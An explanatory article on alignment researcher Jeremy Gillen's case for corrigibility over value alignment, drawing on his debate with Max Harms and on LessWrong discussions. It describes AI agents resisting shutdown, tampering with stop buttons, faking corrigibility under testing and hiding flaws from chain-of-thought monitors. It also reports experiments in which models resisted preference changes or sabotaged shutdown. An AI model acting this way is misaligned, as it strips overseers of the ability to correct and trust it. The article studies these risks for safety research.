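# Jeremy Gillen on corrigibility as a target for AI alignment

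## What is corrigibility, and why would Gillen aim for it before human values?

Corrigibility is a property that some researchers hope to build into advanced artificial intelligence (AI). A corrigible agent has a stable disposition to let its designers correct, change or shut it down, even if they made mistakes when setting its goals. The idea comes from AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people intend. It matters most for systems that can outthink and overpower the people in charge of them.

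Agents don't have such a disposition by default, because almost any goal gives an agent a reason to resist correction. An agent that wants to make paperclips will make fewer of them if someone switches it off or gives it another goal, so it has a reason to protect itself even if nobody gave it a survival instinct. Value alignment, the main alternative to corrigibility, aims to make this resistance harmless by giving the AI human values as its own goals, so that it acts well without needing correction. Researchers disagree about which to attempt first and whether either is achievable.

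Jeremy Gillen is an alignment researcher who would attempt corrigibility before human values. Until 2024 he worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers introduced the term to the field in a 2015 paper. As of April 2025, he described his research on his LessWrong forum profile as mostly "vaguely agent foundations", meaning the theory of what it is for a system to hold beliefs and pursue goals. His main posts there include *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* (January 2023), *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes of training powerful AI* (January 2024) and *Detect Goodhart and shut down* (January 2025). The profile also carries a warning, posted by May 2024, that most of his writing before mid-2023 does not represent his current views on how difficult alignment is. The soft optimization post is from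 that earlier period. His statements about preferring corrigibility to human values date from late 2025.

Most of them come from *AI Corrigibility Debate* (November 2025), a recorded debate with Max Harms, a MIRI researcher and novelist whose research focuses on corrigibility. The podcast host Liron Shapira moderated and openly leaned toward Gillen's side. About fifty minutes in, Gillen's internet connection failed, and he spoke again only near the two-hour mark. In the meantime, Shapira argued for him from notes Gillen had supplied, and Harms drew on the same notes, so Gillen's objections in the middle hour appear only in other people's words.

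### More than an off switch

The LessWrong wiki entry *Corrigibility* (2025) minimally defines a corrigible agent as one that does not interfere with what people would intuitively see as attempts to correct it, or to correct their own mistakes in building it. A stronger form would require the agent to help with such corrections, for instance by rebuilding its shutdown button after someone destroyed it. The entry leaves this requirement out of the basic specification because people might not want an AI actively helping with its own shutdown.

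An AI can be correctable without being corrigible. If OpenAI had found a flaw in GPT-5, its model at the time of the debate, and decided to retrain it, the retraining would have gone ahead because the model had no means of stopping it. Harms told Shapira that such a system is correctable because it is weak, and that this is no evidence of corrigibility. Shapira suggested an easier target for a far more powerful AI, which was a fixed habit of stopping every evening until someone starts it again. Harms replied that the AI could manipulate people into restarting it each morning, or build successors that lack the habit. The company would then have lost control even though the AI still stopped every evening. A corrigible AI with the same power would tell the company about a flaw, stay off while the engineers worked on it, and make sure that any successor it helped to build accepted correction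 too.

### Three ways to build it

Researchers who want this behavior disagree about what inside the agent should produce it. Gillen compared three answers in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (December 2025).

The oldest idea of corrigibility is one Gillen credits to Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder. Designers take a plan for a general AI and modify it so that the agent "somehow understands that it may be flawed". Such an agent would not fight repairs. It would want failsafes in its own mind, including deference to its designers, and it would flag anything strange and avoid drastic actions that might stem from a defect it cannot see. The designers have to get this one property right at the first attempt. They can then improve everything else by trial and error, provided the agent keeps this understanding as it learns more and repairs its own thinking. MIRI's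 worry that corrigibility is anti-natural applies to this last condition.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop the training of AI from human feedback, proposed an agent that needs no special machinery of that kind. *Corrigibility* (Christiano, 2017) describes an "act-based" agent, which serves the short-term preferences of its overseer. One version chooses among actions by predicting how the overseer would answer "how happy would you be if I did this?" The overseer prefers that the agent turn off when someone presses the button, so it turns off. If the agent considers an action because it would deceive the overseer, it can easily predict that the overseer would object. Yudkowsky had suggested that this prediction only looks easy to humans. Christiano answered that judging whether a given plan misleads someone is objectively easier than inventing a good deceptive plan,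 and that a smarter agent will get better at it. He set aside whether the predictor stays reliable outside its training conditions, and offered adversarial training, in which engineers search for inputs that make the system fail, as the most plausible remedy.

Harms makes the principal's control the agent's whole purpose, where the principal is the person or group whose correction the agent accepts. His proposal is called CAST, short for "corrigibility as singular target" (Harms 2024, *0. CAST*). *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms 2025) applied the idea to foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind today's chatbots, and defined the overriding objective as empowering designated human principals to guide, correct and control them. Harms regards obedience, caution, openness and willingness to shut down as consequences of this one goal. In the debate, he gave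 the example of a principal about to step in front of a car. A corrigible agent would pull the principal out of the way, because a dead principal can't correct it. It would not lock the principal in a tower for safety, because that would take away the principal's control.

Harms insists on the word "singular" because an AI that wants to be corrigible and also wants paperclips has to balance the two, and wanting paperclips gives it the usual reasons to resist correction. He says engineers could pursue CAST with any training method, and he presents it as his own research, which MIRI has not endorsed. He has since withdrawn the mathematical measure of corrigibility he published with CAST, saying that it "failed catastrophically".

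Gillen sees a drawback in moving from Yudkowsky's version to Harms's. A CAST agent doesn't have to see itself as possibly flawed. The human and the AI redesign it together, and it stays corrigible through those redesigns because the human wants it to. The AI then refrains from "fixing" its successor only because the human doesn't want it to, which gives it a strong incentive to let the human make certain mistakes. To prevent this, CAST relies on a strict aversion to manipulating the principal. Gillen calls this a tension in the design but doesn't claim that it makes the proposal unworkable.

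Gillen distinguishes more sharply between approaches based on theory and those based on iteration. He groups the MIRI version with research on eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting an AI to report truthfully what it knows, because both try to understand in theory why the desired property would hold. Christiano's agent and the main story told for CAST depend instead on people finding and fixing flaws as they go. They therefore also depend on a basin of attraction, the idea that a nearly corrigible AI will help its designers make it more corrigible. Gillen objects to that dependence rather than to corrigibility itself.

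### Room for error

When Shapira asked Gillen why he opposed Harms, Gillen said, "Corrigibility is a really good target." He valued it for "the ability to make a mistake and not die". Asked to choose between corrigibility and alignment, he chose corrigibility because it leaves more room for error if the designers get it right. In his view, people can iterate toward alignment once they have a corrigible AI, whereas aiming directly for value alignment requires succeeding on the first try.

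Corrigibility has a real but limited advantage over human values as a first target. A powerful AI with slightly wrong values will defend those values, so its makers get no second attempt. A powerful AI that is meant to be corrigible but isn't will also defend itself, leaving its makers no better off. In the comments under his December post, Gillen conceded that mistakes in the mechanism that enforces corrigibility might themselves be impossible to correct, and that the plan rests on a hope that designers will find this mechanism "easier to get right on the first try" than everything else. The argument therefore depends on two premises, that designers will make mistakes in an AI's goals, which hardly anyone in this debate disputes, and that stable correctability is easier to get right without later correction than the whole of human values.

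Harms defends the second premise by arguing that corrigibility is simpler than human values. He told Shapira that human values include the love of blue skies, lazy afternoons and humor, along with much else that evolution and culture happened to produce. An AI that received most of these values could still fill the future with only the things its makers remembered to include. He thinks corrigibility has a simple core that training has some chance of conveying. He also claims that an almost good AI is very bad, while an almost corrigible one may report its own defects and let people repair them.

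Gillen accepts corrigibility as the better target, but he doesn't rely on its being simple. He told Shapira that he had "more trouble than Max" in seeing a simple core. He also didn't think corrigibility was more complex than human values, and said he had no good way to judge. He later explained that many solutions fit the data in a training process, and that the process settles on one according to its inductive biases, which are built-in leanings toward some kinds of solution. Harms's argument therefore works only if what seems simple to a human is also simple under those biases, and this has to hold for a complete corrigible intelligence. Harms answered that simplicity is relative. He has written at length about corrigibility and would do far worse at moral philosophy, while even simpler goals, such as making as much diamond as possible, look fatal. His answer mainly compares how hard the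 ideas are for people to explain, so it leaves Gillen's question about the training process open.

Shapira also read out a criticism from Gillen's notes that corrigibility might have so many versions that the word doesn't refer to anything definite for an AI to learn. Harms admitted to the same worry. He thinks that he, Yudkowsky and Christiano are describing different parts of the same concept, and he proposed testing this by asking many people what a perfectly corrigible agent would do in a given situation and seeing whether they agree. In 2017, Christiano gave about even odds that there is a clean concept of corrigibility that people can state in advance and that matters for analyzing AI systems.

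A month after the debate, Gillen wrote something that seems to conflict with his earlier statement. When a commenter objected that it is not conceptually complex to describe an agent that looks after someone's interests, Gillen agreed, and said that conceptual simplicity was "a large part of the motivation for pursuing this". He said the difficulty is in designing an implementation that keeps the property when the agent reflects on itself and that generalizes properly, and in telling apart implementations that look the same during training. The two statements are consistent if he means that the requirement (stay correctable whatever else we got wrong) is simple, but doubts that any simple mechanism meets it. He has not said that this is how he reconciles them. It would still be wrong to say he believes that corrigibility is simple in the sense Harms needs, or that simplicity plays no part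 in its appeal.

### The case for human values

Playing devil's advocate in the debate, Shapira argued that value alignment is the more valuable goal. Under Yudkowsky's proposal of coherent extrapolated volition, an AI would work out what humanity really wants and make sure humanity gets it, leaving no further goal to iterate toward. Harms agreed that this is the only goal that makes sense in the very long run, and called corrigibility a stepping stone to it. He and Gillen differ very little on this point. Both would build corrigibility first because it keeps the later goal possible.

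A subtler objection is that an AI with good values might be corrigible as a result. People want to be able to correct their machines, so an AI that cared about what people want would let them. The standard reply, from Christiano, is that an agent that accepts correction only as a means to long-term values it shares with its overseer will stop accepting it as soon as those values diverge slightly, which is when correction is needed, and the two will become adversaries.

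The commenter under Gillen's post offered a version meant to address this reply. The AI would know that its job is to serve people's interests and that it does not yet fully know what those are, so it would ask questions, study people and revise its beliefs whenever they corrected it. Gillen answered that this is corrigible behavior produced by the wrong mechanism, because it stops after some number of updates. Once the agent believes it has learned what people want, it learns nothing new from further corrections and has no reason left to defer. The commenter thought that deference beyond that point was an impossible demand. They argued that a sufficiently good reasoner would by then know human values at least as well as its correctors, and that strong new evidence could always lead it to reconsider.

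That is a fair answer if the designers built the learning process correctly. Gillen is worried about design errors that an agent has no reason to fix when it reflects on itself. If it uses the wrong rule to infer values from evidence, it will become confident in the wrong values, and more evidence won't help because it will interpret everything, including every protest, by the same rule. The exchange broke off before either of them persuaded the other, but it shows that Gillen wants corrigibility in addition to a willingness to learn, to protect against mistakes in how the agent learns.

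Value alignment has one advantage that Gillen's argument doesn't affect. A corrigible AI serves its principal, who may be a tyrant, and the ability to correct mistakes doesn't protect against a principal who is getting what they want. Harms lists misuse as the most notable danger of his own proposal. He says such a system must answer only to wise representatives, but he doesn't claim that the world has a way to choose them.

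### Why the choice hardly matters yet

Gillen prefers corrigibility as a target, but he does not expect a better target to help if the training process cannot reliably hit any target. "In the current paradigm, it doesn't make a difference," he told Shapira, "so you could flip a coin." He put the chance of catastrophe at probably above 90 percent and below 99 percent if the world rushes into superintelligence.

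Gillen still ranks targets when asked. AI companies commonly train chatbots to be helpful, harmless and honest. Harms imagined a stranger asking Anthropic's model Claude for help setting up a laboratory to develop vaccines against engineered viruses. He argued that Claude should check with Anthropic, its principal, rather than guess at the stranger's motives or simply refuse. Gillen agreed, and added that the companies' formula is meant for public chatbots, which is a different problem from an AI helping to design its next version. When Shapira later pressed him on whether corrigibility is a better target than the companies' in general, Gillen guessed that it is. He said he rarely thinks about what the companies are doing because it is "so far from being sane".

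Gillen said the choice between corrigibility and human values would start to matter once people had a very different AI tech stack and a much deeper understanding of how such systems work. They should then engineer corrigibility in rather than try to load human values into the machine, which would give them "slightly more room to maneuver". He found it hard to quantify how much of the whole problem this would solve. Harms is nearly as modest about present-day systems. He said that persuading Anthropic and its competitors to adopt corrigibility would not change his own estimate of the odds, since it would remove one source of danger and leave the others in place. In his CAST overview, he writes that people who think current training methods are doomed should still aim for corrigibility once someone finds a method that isn't. Gillen roughly agrees with that, but he disputes Harms's plan for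 getting there sooner, which is to train an imperfectly corrigible AI, look for the ways it falls short, and patch them one by one.

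## Does becoming more capable push an agent away from corrigibility?

MIRI's researchers think it does. They call corrigibility anti-natural, meaning that the reasoning that makes an agent capable also tends to remove its willingness to accept correction. They make this argument in an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The LessWrong post *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* reproduces the relevant parts.

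The argument starts with an agent that predicts the outcome of each action and takes the action whose outcome scores best by its goal. Almost any goal gives such an agent a reason to resist correction, as with the agent that wants paperclips.

A weak agent has the same reason to resist correction but can't do much about it. Solving hard problems requires finding ways around obstacles that nobody foresaw, and a capable agent can use the same skill to get around its designers' guardrails. The designers could add an exception, so that the agent suspends its problem-solving whenever they try to correct it, but MIRI's researchers expect any such exception to be fragile. They think an attempt to build an agent that is both very capable and very corrigible will probably fail on at least one of the two.

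### The paperclip maker's stop button

Around 2014, MIRI's researchers tried to solve a small version of the problem. In it, an agent has a stop button and two utility functions, which score outcomes. U1 counts paperclips and U2 rewards a clean shutdown. Pressing the button should switch the agent from maximizing U1 to maximizing U2.

It is easy to write code that does this, but a smart agent can read the code. While the agent is maximizing U1, it expects that pressing the button would mean fewer paperclips, so it guards the button or deletes the lines that make it work. MIRI wanted an agent that would leave the button alone, preserve the code and install the same button in any AI it built.

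One repair is to give the agent a single function, V, which equals U1 if nobody presses the button and U2 if somebody does. The agent keeps the code, since making paperclips after a press would score badly under V, and it builds successors that follow V too. But V also gives it a reason to influence whether anyone presses the button. If it expects 1,000 points from paperclips and 10 from shutting down, it will keep people away from the button, and if those scores are reversed, it will frighten people into pressing it.

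Utility indifference is an attempt to remove that preference. The designers add a compensating amount, C, to the shutdown score:

V = U1 if nobody presses the button, and U2 + C if somebody does, where C = (expected U1 without a press) − (expected U2 with a press).

In the example, C is 990, so the agent expects 1,000 points either way and has no reason to interfere. If C stays fixed, this works only until circumstances change. If a factory burns down and the agent now expects 400 points from paperclips, shutdown is still worth 1,000, so the agent wants someone to press the button. The designers could recalculate C continually, but the agent would then plan as if nobody will ever press the button. MIRI's researchers found that any agent that plans this way has a strange incentive to terrify people into pressing the button whenever it has a setback. Setbacks would then happen only in futures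 where someone presses the button, and because the agent has ruled those out, it would expect to have no setbacks.

Indifference also fails to carry over to successors. Harms told Shapira that an indifferent "Clippy 3.0" would not build an indifferent Clippy 4.0. This is because the compensation makes up for whatever the agent would lose after a button press, including the loss from a successor that ignores the button. So the agent gains nothing by giving its successor a working button, and a successor that nobody can interrupt may make more paperclips. An agent without the compensation would give its successor the button, but it would also want to control the button.

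MIRI ran workshops on the problem with mathematicians, and nobody found a good solution. Its researchers took this as a warning, because if there were a natural design for an AI that lets people fix its mistakes, they would expect it to show up in simple models. A commenter on the LessWrong post disputed that the toy problem is still open, arguing that indifference plus a known tweak fully solves the narrow problem of switching between U1 and U2, leaving the agent no incentive to control the button at any moment. The commenter didn't say whether the agent would build the button into its successors, which MIRI also required.

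Aran Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* presents a complete formal solution for the off-switch game, a related model in which an agent can let a human decide whether to switch it off. His agent has five separate utilities, ranked from deference at the top to the assigned task at the bottom, so that no gain on a lower one can outweigh a loss on a higher one. The result counts against any claim that corrigibility is mathematically impossible. But MIRI's claim is about what capable reasoning tends to do, and a proof about an agent with this structure doesn't show that a powerful AI would acquire or keep that structure.

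### An agent that trusts itself

Gillen's own version of the argument is about the agent's confidence in itself. In *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, he compares MIRI's kind of corrigible agent, which understands that it may be flawed, to a rule utilitarian. A rule utilitarian follows rules that produce good results overall, such as keeping promises, while an act utilitarian breaks a promise whenever that would do more good. Act utilitarianism is strictly better for an agent that fully trusts its beliefs and its way of making decisions. A rule such as letting the designers correct it is worth keeping only while the agent thinks it might be wrong about the exceptions.

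A stable rule utilitarian must therefore never become confident about certain parts of its own reasoning, even though it must routinely become confident about other things. Gillen says this is possible in principle, because it is easy to construct a toy prior (a set of starting probabilities) in which the probabilities of certain abstract beliefs never change. One way is to give a Bayesian reasoner two hypotheses, "my goals are sound" and "my goals contain a flaw", that predict exactly the same observations. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds between two hypotheses by how much better one of them predicted the evidence. Since these two always predict it equally well, that factor is always 1 and the odds never change.

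Gillen thinks it would be "an impressive achievement" to build this into a realistic general reasoner. Such a reasoner improves by studying its own mistakes, and a long record of being right is evidence that it is reliable. The designers would have to keep that evidence from weakening one particular doubt, without damaging the learning that makes the system useful. In the debate, Gillen made a similar point about strict rules in general. He said an agent will often want to self-modify them away because they conflict with its wish to get better at its goal.

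This claim is more modest than MIRI's, because it allows that good engineering could resist the pressure that grows with an agent's record of success. Gillen has written little else about this part of the problem, though in an undated comment he mentioned an unposted draft on why the shutdown problem is hard.

### Must useful AI plan towards outcomes?

All of these arguments assume an agent that chooses actions for their results. Gillen and Peter Barnett defended that assumption in *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes* (2024). The paper is about AI that could dramatically speed up scientific work on the scale of the Manhattan Project or curing cancer. Such work runs into many new and varied obstacles. Gillen and Barnett argue that an AI able to overcome them will be approximately consequentialist, meaning its behavior is well described as taking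 actions to bring about certain outcomes.

A reader objected that an AI might solve technical problems without considering what its answers do in the world, because that would be simpler. Gillen agreed that this works for chess and formal proofs, where designers can define a solution without mentioning the future. He didn't think it works for a fusion rocket, because an AI that ignores what happens when people build its design can't reject a design that fails because of a weakness in the metal. He considered whether the AI could instead plan for an imaginary world just similar enough to ours to define the task, but he couldn't see why that would be simpler than planning for the real one.

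I would put the gap in this defense elsewhere.

Designing a rocket that works requires attention to what happens to the rocket, but not to whether someone replaces the designer. Thomas Kwa, another alignment researcher, made a similar point in a reply to Gillen. He thinks novel science requires less agency than human scientists have, since they also have biological drives, goals besides science, a readiness to use any means that works and a desire to stop people from interrupting them. But he doubts that limiting an AI's agency would be enough unless the problem is easy. The 2024 argument gives reason to think a scientific AI will likely plan around obstacles, but a further argument is needed to show that it will treat its own designers as obstacles.

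Other critics object to the mathematics. Commenters on the LessWrong post pointed out that MIRI's 2015 paper covers only agents that maximize expected utility, and that people, animals, companies and language models don't fit that description well. The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed an alternative, an agent with incomplete preferences, which prefers neither outcome in some pairs. The usual worry is that a very capable agent would modify itself to fill these gaps, because others could exploit them through a series of trades that leave it worse off. One commenter thought designers could probably train against this.

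The experiments cited in that discussion show that trained models sometimes resist correction, but not that resistance rises with capability. MIRI's supplement mentions a 2024 result in which Claude 3 Opus resisted changes to its preferences, and says that informed people had predicted this since the 2000s. A commenter replied that follow-up work found equally capable models that don't behave this way. Palisade Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behavior, reported models sabotaging a shutdown mechanism. The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda attributed this to confusion about their instructions, but a Palisade employee replied that some models still did it when told explicitly which instruction took priority.

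### Deference that runs out

If self-trust is the danger, designers might try to keep an AI uncertain about what people want. This is the approach of CHAI, Stuart Russell's alignment group at Berkeley, and MIRI's objection to it is called fully updated deference. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the objection with an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favorite color but isn't quite sure which color that is. The AI has a reason to accept correction about the color but not about the paperclips.

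Even when an agent is uncertain about the right question, that uncertainty shrinks as the agent becomes more capable, and so does its reason to defer. Suppose an agent can carry out a plan or leave the decision to people, and a good plan gains as much as a bad one loses. Let p be the agent's probability that the plan is good, and e the rate at which people misjudge plans. If a good plan is worth 1, the expected value of leaving the decision to people exceeds that of acting alone by (1 − p) − e. If people are wrong 5 percent of the time, deferring is better only while the agent's doubt is above 5 percent. An agent that is 99.9 percent sure the plan is good and then hears an objection will still be about 98 percent sure, and will go ahead.

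Gillen raised this problem in December 2025 against Roger Dearnaley, the commenter who proposed an AI that learns people's interests. Dearnaley is an AI engineer who argues that this kind of value learning converges to full alignment "by construction". He replied that a Bayesian never stops being correctable. If the sun stopped rising in the east, people would change their minds, and a few failed sunrises would change them a lot. Similarly, about 30 bits of evidence that people want to shut the AI down, a one-in-a-billion surprise, should make it look for a hypothesis it has missed. On the numbers above, seven independent objections would supply that much evidence.

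He is wrong about one supporting claim, that a Bayesian's next update has an even chance of being downward. The possible updates, weighted by probability, average to zero, so a very confident agent will usually become slightly more confident and occasionally become much less confident. His main point still holds, since enough surprising evidence should move a good reasoner. But how much evidence a protest provides depends on how likely the agent thinks people are to protest when it is right. If it expects them to panic at good plans, a thousand protests may barely change its view. Dearnaley's example requires people to look "legitimately scared and not confused", and the agent judges whether they do. A flaw in how it reads people would therefore persist, as Gillen feared.

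Dearnaley accepts that uncertainty can't support unlimited deference, but thinks it unreasonable to ask a rational agent to keep deferring to people it has found to be confused or untruthful. Losing that deference does little harm if the agent has learned well, but corrigibility is meant for the case where it hasn't. Simon Skade, who made a similar argument in another LessWrong discussion, added that an AI of this type would stop accepting correction once it was generally as smart as a very smart human, well before superintelligence.

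Dearnaley argues further in *Alignment has a Basin of Attraction* that a smart AI can recognize its utility function as the work of fallible people, and any mismatch with their wishes as a design flaw. He grants that an AI judging by its current function will oppose changing it, but says that a function which may be faulty is an unreliable guide to whether it should be changed. Only an agent that already cares more about its makers' wishes than about its current goal would be persuaded, and he lists that kind of unselfishness among his requirements. He also calls unlimited deference logically impossible, but this could be true only of an agent that defers solely because it is uncertain.

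### Corrigibility as the only goal

Harms gives a different reason for an agent to defer. In his view, MIRI went wrong by giving an agent some other goal and then trying to add a stop button. He compares this to growing an animal's organs separately and stitching them together. A CAST agent has no other goal to protect. It also has a reason to make its successors corrigible, because a successor that ignored the principal would take away the principal's control.

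He supports this with an imaginary robot called SleepyBot, which wants only to switch itself off. It might fight anyone who kept it awake, but more intelligence would not make it take over the universe. Harms and Shapira agreed that nobody knows how to train such a robot reliably. The thought experiment still shows that the pressure MIRI describes comes from an agent's goal together with its capability, not from capability alone.

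Gillen worries that a CAST agent has an incentive to let its principal make certain mistakes. This concern matters most when the two design a successor together. Suppose the principal is about to approve a looser definition of "control" that the next version could satisfy more easily. If the agent would score well by its present goal after the change, it has a reason to keep quiet. Harms could answer that a principal who lacks important information isn't in control, so a truly corrigible agent would speak up. That answer works if the agent's idea of control is already correct. If that idea is slightly wrong, the agent's strict aversion to manipulation has to stop it from keeping quiet, and a confident agent might again do better without that rule.

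Harms doesn't claim to have refuted anti-naturalness. He dislikes the word, because a property can oppose the usual drives towards power and survival and still be natural in other ways. In a comment on *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, he wrote that there are theoretical arguments that nearly corrigible agents will become more corrigible and others that they will become less so, and that he doesn't see why Yudkowsky and Soares are so sure which will happen. He thinks people basically have to test it and then hope that a good result carries over to superintelligence. He considers this so risky that he would much rather nobody built a superintelligence.

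## Why does Gillen expect testing and patching to fail?

Gillen doesn't expect good test results to carry over to a much more powerful AI. Harms's plan depends on this, because it starts with an imperfectly corrigible AI and improves it by finding and fixing its flaws. The plan relies on the basin of attraction, an idea Christiano introduced in 2017.

### The case for a basin

Most agents would build successors that share their own preferences. If an AI's makers gave it a slightly distorted version of what they want, it would pass the distortion on, and later generations might make it worse. Christiano argued in *Corrigibility* that a corrigible agent instead wants its successors to share its overseer's preferences. It may know these only roughly, but it knows that the overseer would like the approximation to improve. So its makers don't need to hit an exact target, since any AI that starts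 close enough will help them bring it closer. Christiano compared this to walking along the bottom of a ravine rather than a balance beam.

He acknowledged that some changes that look small could still produce an agent that refuses correction, so engineers have to design agents whose likely successors all remain corrigible. He also granted that if an AI learns corrigibility through training, the learning can be unreliable, and corrigibility alone doesn't protect against that. Yudkowsky had warned that an AI might seem corrigible while it was less intelligent than people, then behave in extreme ways once it became more intelligent and reconsidered the same principle. Christiano wasn't persuaded, because he expected corrigibility to shape how the agent reasons and didn't think the agent would treat it as a principle to reconsider.

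Harms gave a more practical version in the debate. He asked what happens if training narrowly fails to produce SleepyBot, the imaginary robot that wants only to switch itself off. The result might shut down harmlessly, but it wouldn't help anyone build a better one. A nearly corrigible AI might work out that a certain input would make it try to take over, and tell its engineers so that they could shut it down, fix the flaw and restart something a little more corrigible. Harms doesn't claim that this works from any starting point, and he said that the AI kills everyone if training misses by enough.

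### What patching leaves behind

Gillen objects to the repair step. His argument in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* comes down to four premises:

1. Tests show engineers only the flaws that are visible under test conditions.
2. The easiest way to fix a flaw is to train against examples of the bad behavior. The behavior goes away, but engineers can't tell whether they removed its cause or taught the AI to pass the tests.
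3. An AI that helps with research will later act under very different conditions. It will have improved itself, learned from long experience and gained many more options, and these changes can expose flaws that the tests missed.
4. Nobody can yet predict how a trained AI will behave across such a distribution shift, or whether a patch will hold on the other side.

Gillen concludes that engineers will quickly fix every problem they can detect, then run out of "fuel" before they reach the main ones. By "fuel" he means people's ability to correct the AI's course, which requires enough theory to extrapolate from safe tests to unsafe settings.

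Gillen's main example is a cargo ship. A builder must promise a customer that the ship will survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear, but can test it only on a lake. Each test is cheap, money is almost unlimited, and nobody has built a ship like this before. The easy part is finding and fixing the leaks, drag and poor handling under load until the ship passes every test. The harder part is preparing for a storm, which strains a ship in ways no lake can. The builder has to estimate the largest forces that waves could exert, work out how strong each part must be and test the parts separately. The builder must also allow for salt, sea life, sand, minor collisions and human error, and plan inspections to catch early signs of failure. Gillen thinks a careful builder would succeed, but one who fixed only what went wrong on the lake would fail, and one who made blind changes until each problem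 disappeared would have no hope.

For an AI, the lake is the period when it controls little, has learned little since its training and hasn't thought about improving itself. The storm comes after it has helped run ten large research projects, designed improvements to itself that the engineers approved, and thought deeply about why it does what it does. The change is gradual, but engineers have no equivalent of the builder's wave calculations to predict how it will affect the AI.

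Gillen gave rusted bolts as an example of a weakness that is hard to notice during development, and Dearnaley replied that engineers can test for it. They damage the paint on copies of the joints, leave them in warm seawater for a month to produce ten years' worth of corrosion, and measure how much force they can take. He expects AI safety to develop many similarly boring procedures as it matures. But the bolt test is informative only because engineers know that warm seawater speeds up the same rusting that happens at sea, and can calculate the force of a freak wave. Nobody knows what test could stand in for years of self-improvement. Dearnaley's example shows what a mature field could do, but it depends on the kind of theory that Gillen says is missing.

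Seth Herd, an alignment researcher who studies how language models might develop into general AI, pointed out that optimists may think the ocean is a lot like the lake, so a ship built to twice the necessary strength will be fine. Gillen agreed that many people seem to think this way. He said the remedy is to think through the specific changes an AI will undergo, which takes a fairly detailed model of how intelligence works.

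### Flaws that pass every test

Gillen uses examples from human psychology to show what could survive testing, while admitting that they anthropomorphize AI. A person may have habits that please parents and teachers, then drop some after examining which are worth keeping. Another may behave well by seeking the approval of an imagined mentor, but consult this mentor only when the mentor seems to know more. As this person learns, the mentor stops mattering, and until then an observer might see only good behavior. Both people change by getting better at thinking, which researchers also want the AI to do.

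A failure occurs only if the design leaves something unspecified, which in these examples is the reason for the good behavior, and conditions then change in a way that makes the unspecified part matter. Gillen thinks ordinary training would probably remove any flaw that showed up without such a change. One commenter accepted that many events might expose a bad motive, but asked why the AI would have one. Gillen answered that the training process is underspecified, meaning that many different motives would produce the same results in it. He thought the AI was unlikely to start without flaws and that the process for improving it wouldn't fix large classes of them, but he didn't claim to be sure that it has no corrigible motive.

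Harms has listed more than thirty things that people would want from a corrigible AI, such as honesty and not acting too fast for them to control. He told Shapira that training on such a list item by item would fail, just as a ship built from a list of parts would capsize in a strong wind. Where training leaves open what the AI learns, he hopes it will find the one simple principle behind the list, as a shipbuilder might discover seaworthiness.

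Gillen answers this hope in the debate with an argument about inductive biases. Suppose two AIs do equally well in training, one because it keeps its principal in control and the other because it does whatever its graders would approve of. Training may reach the second motive more easily, even though a person might find the first simpler to state. Harms has not shown that the biases of the training process match a person's idea of simplicity.

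### Objections and replies

Interpretability, the study of an AI's internal workings, can sometimes reveal problems that don't show in its behavior, and a better understanding of how training generalizes would make patches less of a guess. Gillen agrees that both improve the odds, but he expects the benefit to level off quickly as the visible problems run out. Developers must then choose whether to continue or to stop until they can engineer corrigibility that survives the distribution shift. To make that choice, they need to know how much risk remains at that point.

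Engineers could also take the AI through the shift slowly, and keep trying to provoke bad behavior and train against it while the AI did research and helped to redesign itself. Gillen doesn't expect this to help much, because by then the AI would be a better researcher than humans and would understand its situation. If it discovered that it would rather not be perfectly corrigible, the engineers might never see any evidence of this. "It's not hard to pass corrigibility tests if you know you're being tested," he writes. If they did find evidence, they would still be patching the problem with the same training methods, which could remove the evidence without removing the cause.

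Many current models write out their reasoning step by step in a chain of thought, which engineers can read for signs of trouble. Gillen doubts that most of the relevant failures would appear there in time. People may not think about a goal until it seems within reach, or notice that a habit is holding them back until they are about to drop it. He also argues that a model must roughly plan a paragraph before it starts writing, so it can probably consider the consequences of writing down a thought. In a more capable AI, this would make it hard to tell whether a patch had fixed a problem or hidden it.

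Gillen expects engineers to find some ambiguous but worrying thoughts, retrain the model until these mostly disappear, and then trust it with more freedom. The scenario forecast *AI 2027* has a hopeful ending in which a company tries out training environments and reads the chains of thought to see which goals the AI learned. Gillen called this strategy "alchemy" because it finds training environments that make an AI's reasoning look corrigible, whether or not the AI is.

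Gillen conceded more when a commenter asked whether an AI could report a problem just as it begins. Before the shift, the AI can only guess at its future flaws, much as the researchers do, and afterwards it may no longer want to help. The commenter suggested there could be a period in between when the AI notices a problem and still wants to report it. Gillen agreed. For example, an AI that defers to an imagined overseer might gradually notice that it is outgrowing the overseer and feel compelled to say so. But he thought most of his other examples were more abrupt, since people usually stop endorsing a habit as soon as they examine it.

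The commenter replied that people often take a long time to change a habit they have rejected, and that they tend to lose their religion in stages. Gillen agreed that religion was a decent analogy, and compared the engineers to a pastor who tries to catch the doubts early and sometimes succeeds. He added that an AI doing AI research has more ways to change itself than a person does, and more at stake. He said he wasn't claiming a strict dilemma, only that the paths from one state to the other are varied and "hard to catch, even from the inside".

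That concession weakens the argument. If an AI reports some of its flaws as they emerge, engineers will keep learning about flaws after their own tests stop finding any. They would still have to fix those flaws with methods that might only hide them. How much the warnings help depends on what share of the dangerous flaws emerge slowly, and neither Gillen nor the commenter estimated that share.

### A judgment, not a measurement

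Gillen concludes that the iterative path is "near guaranteed to fail", meaning that the intended corrigibility won't survive the distribution shift. He reached this estimate by imagining several ways an AI might work, looking for changes to each design that tests wouldn't detect, and judging how plausible each one was. He says he would assess a new bridge or moon lander the same way if he had no better estimates from past experience. He warns that people who look for flaws may overestimate the risk by imagining very implausible ones. They can also underestimate it if they fixate on how a design is supposed to work and fail to imagine other ways it could pass the tests.

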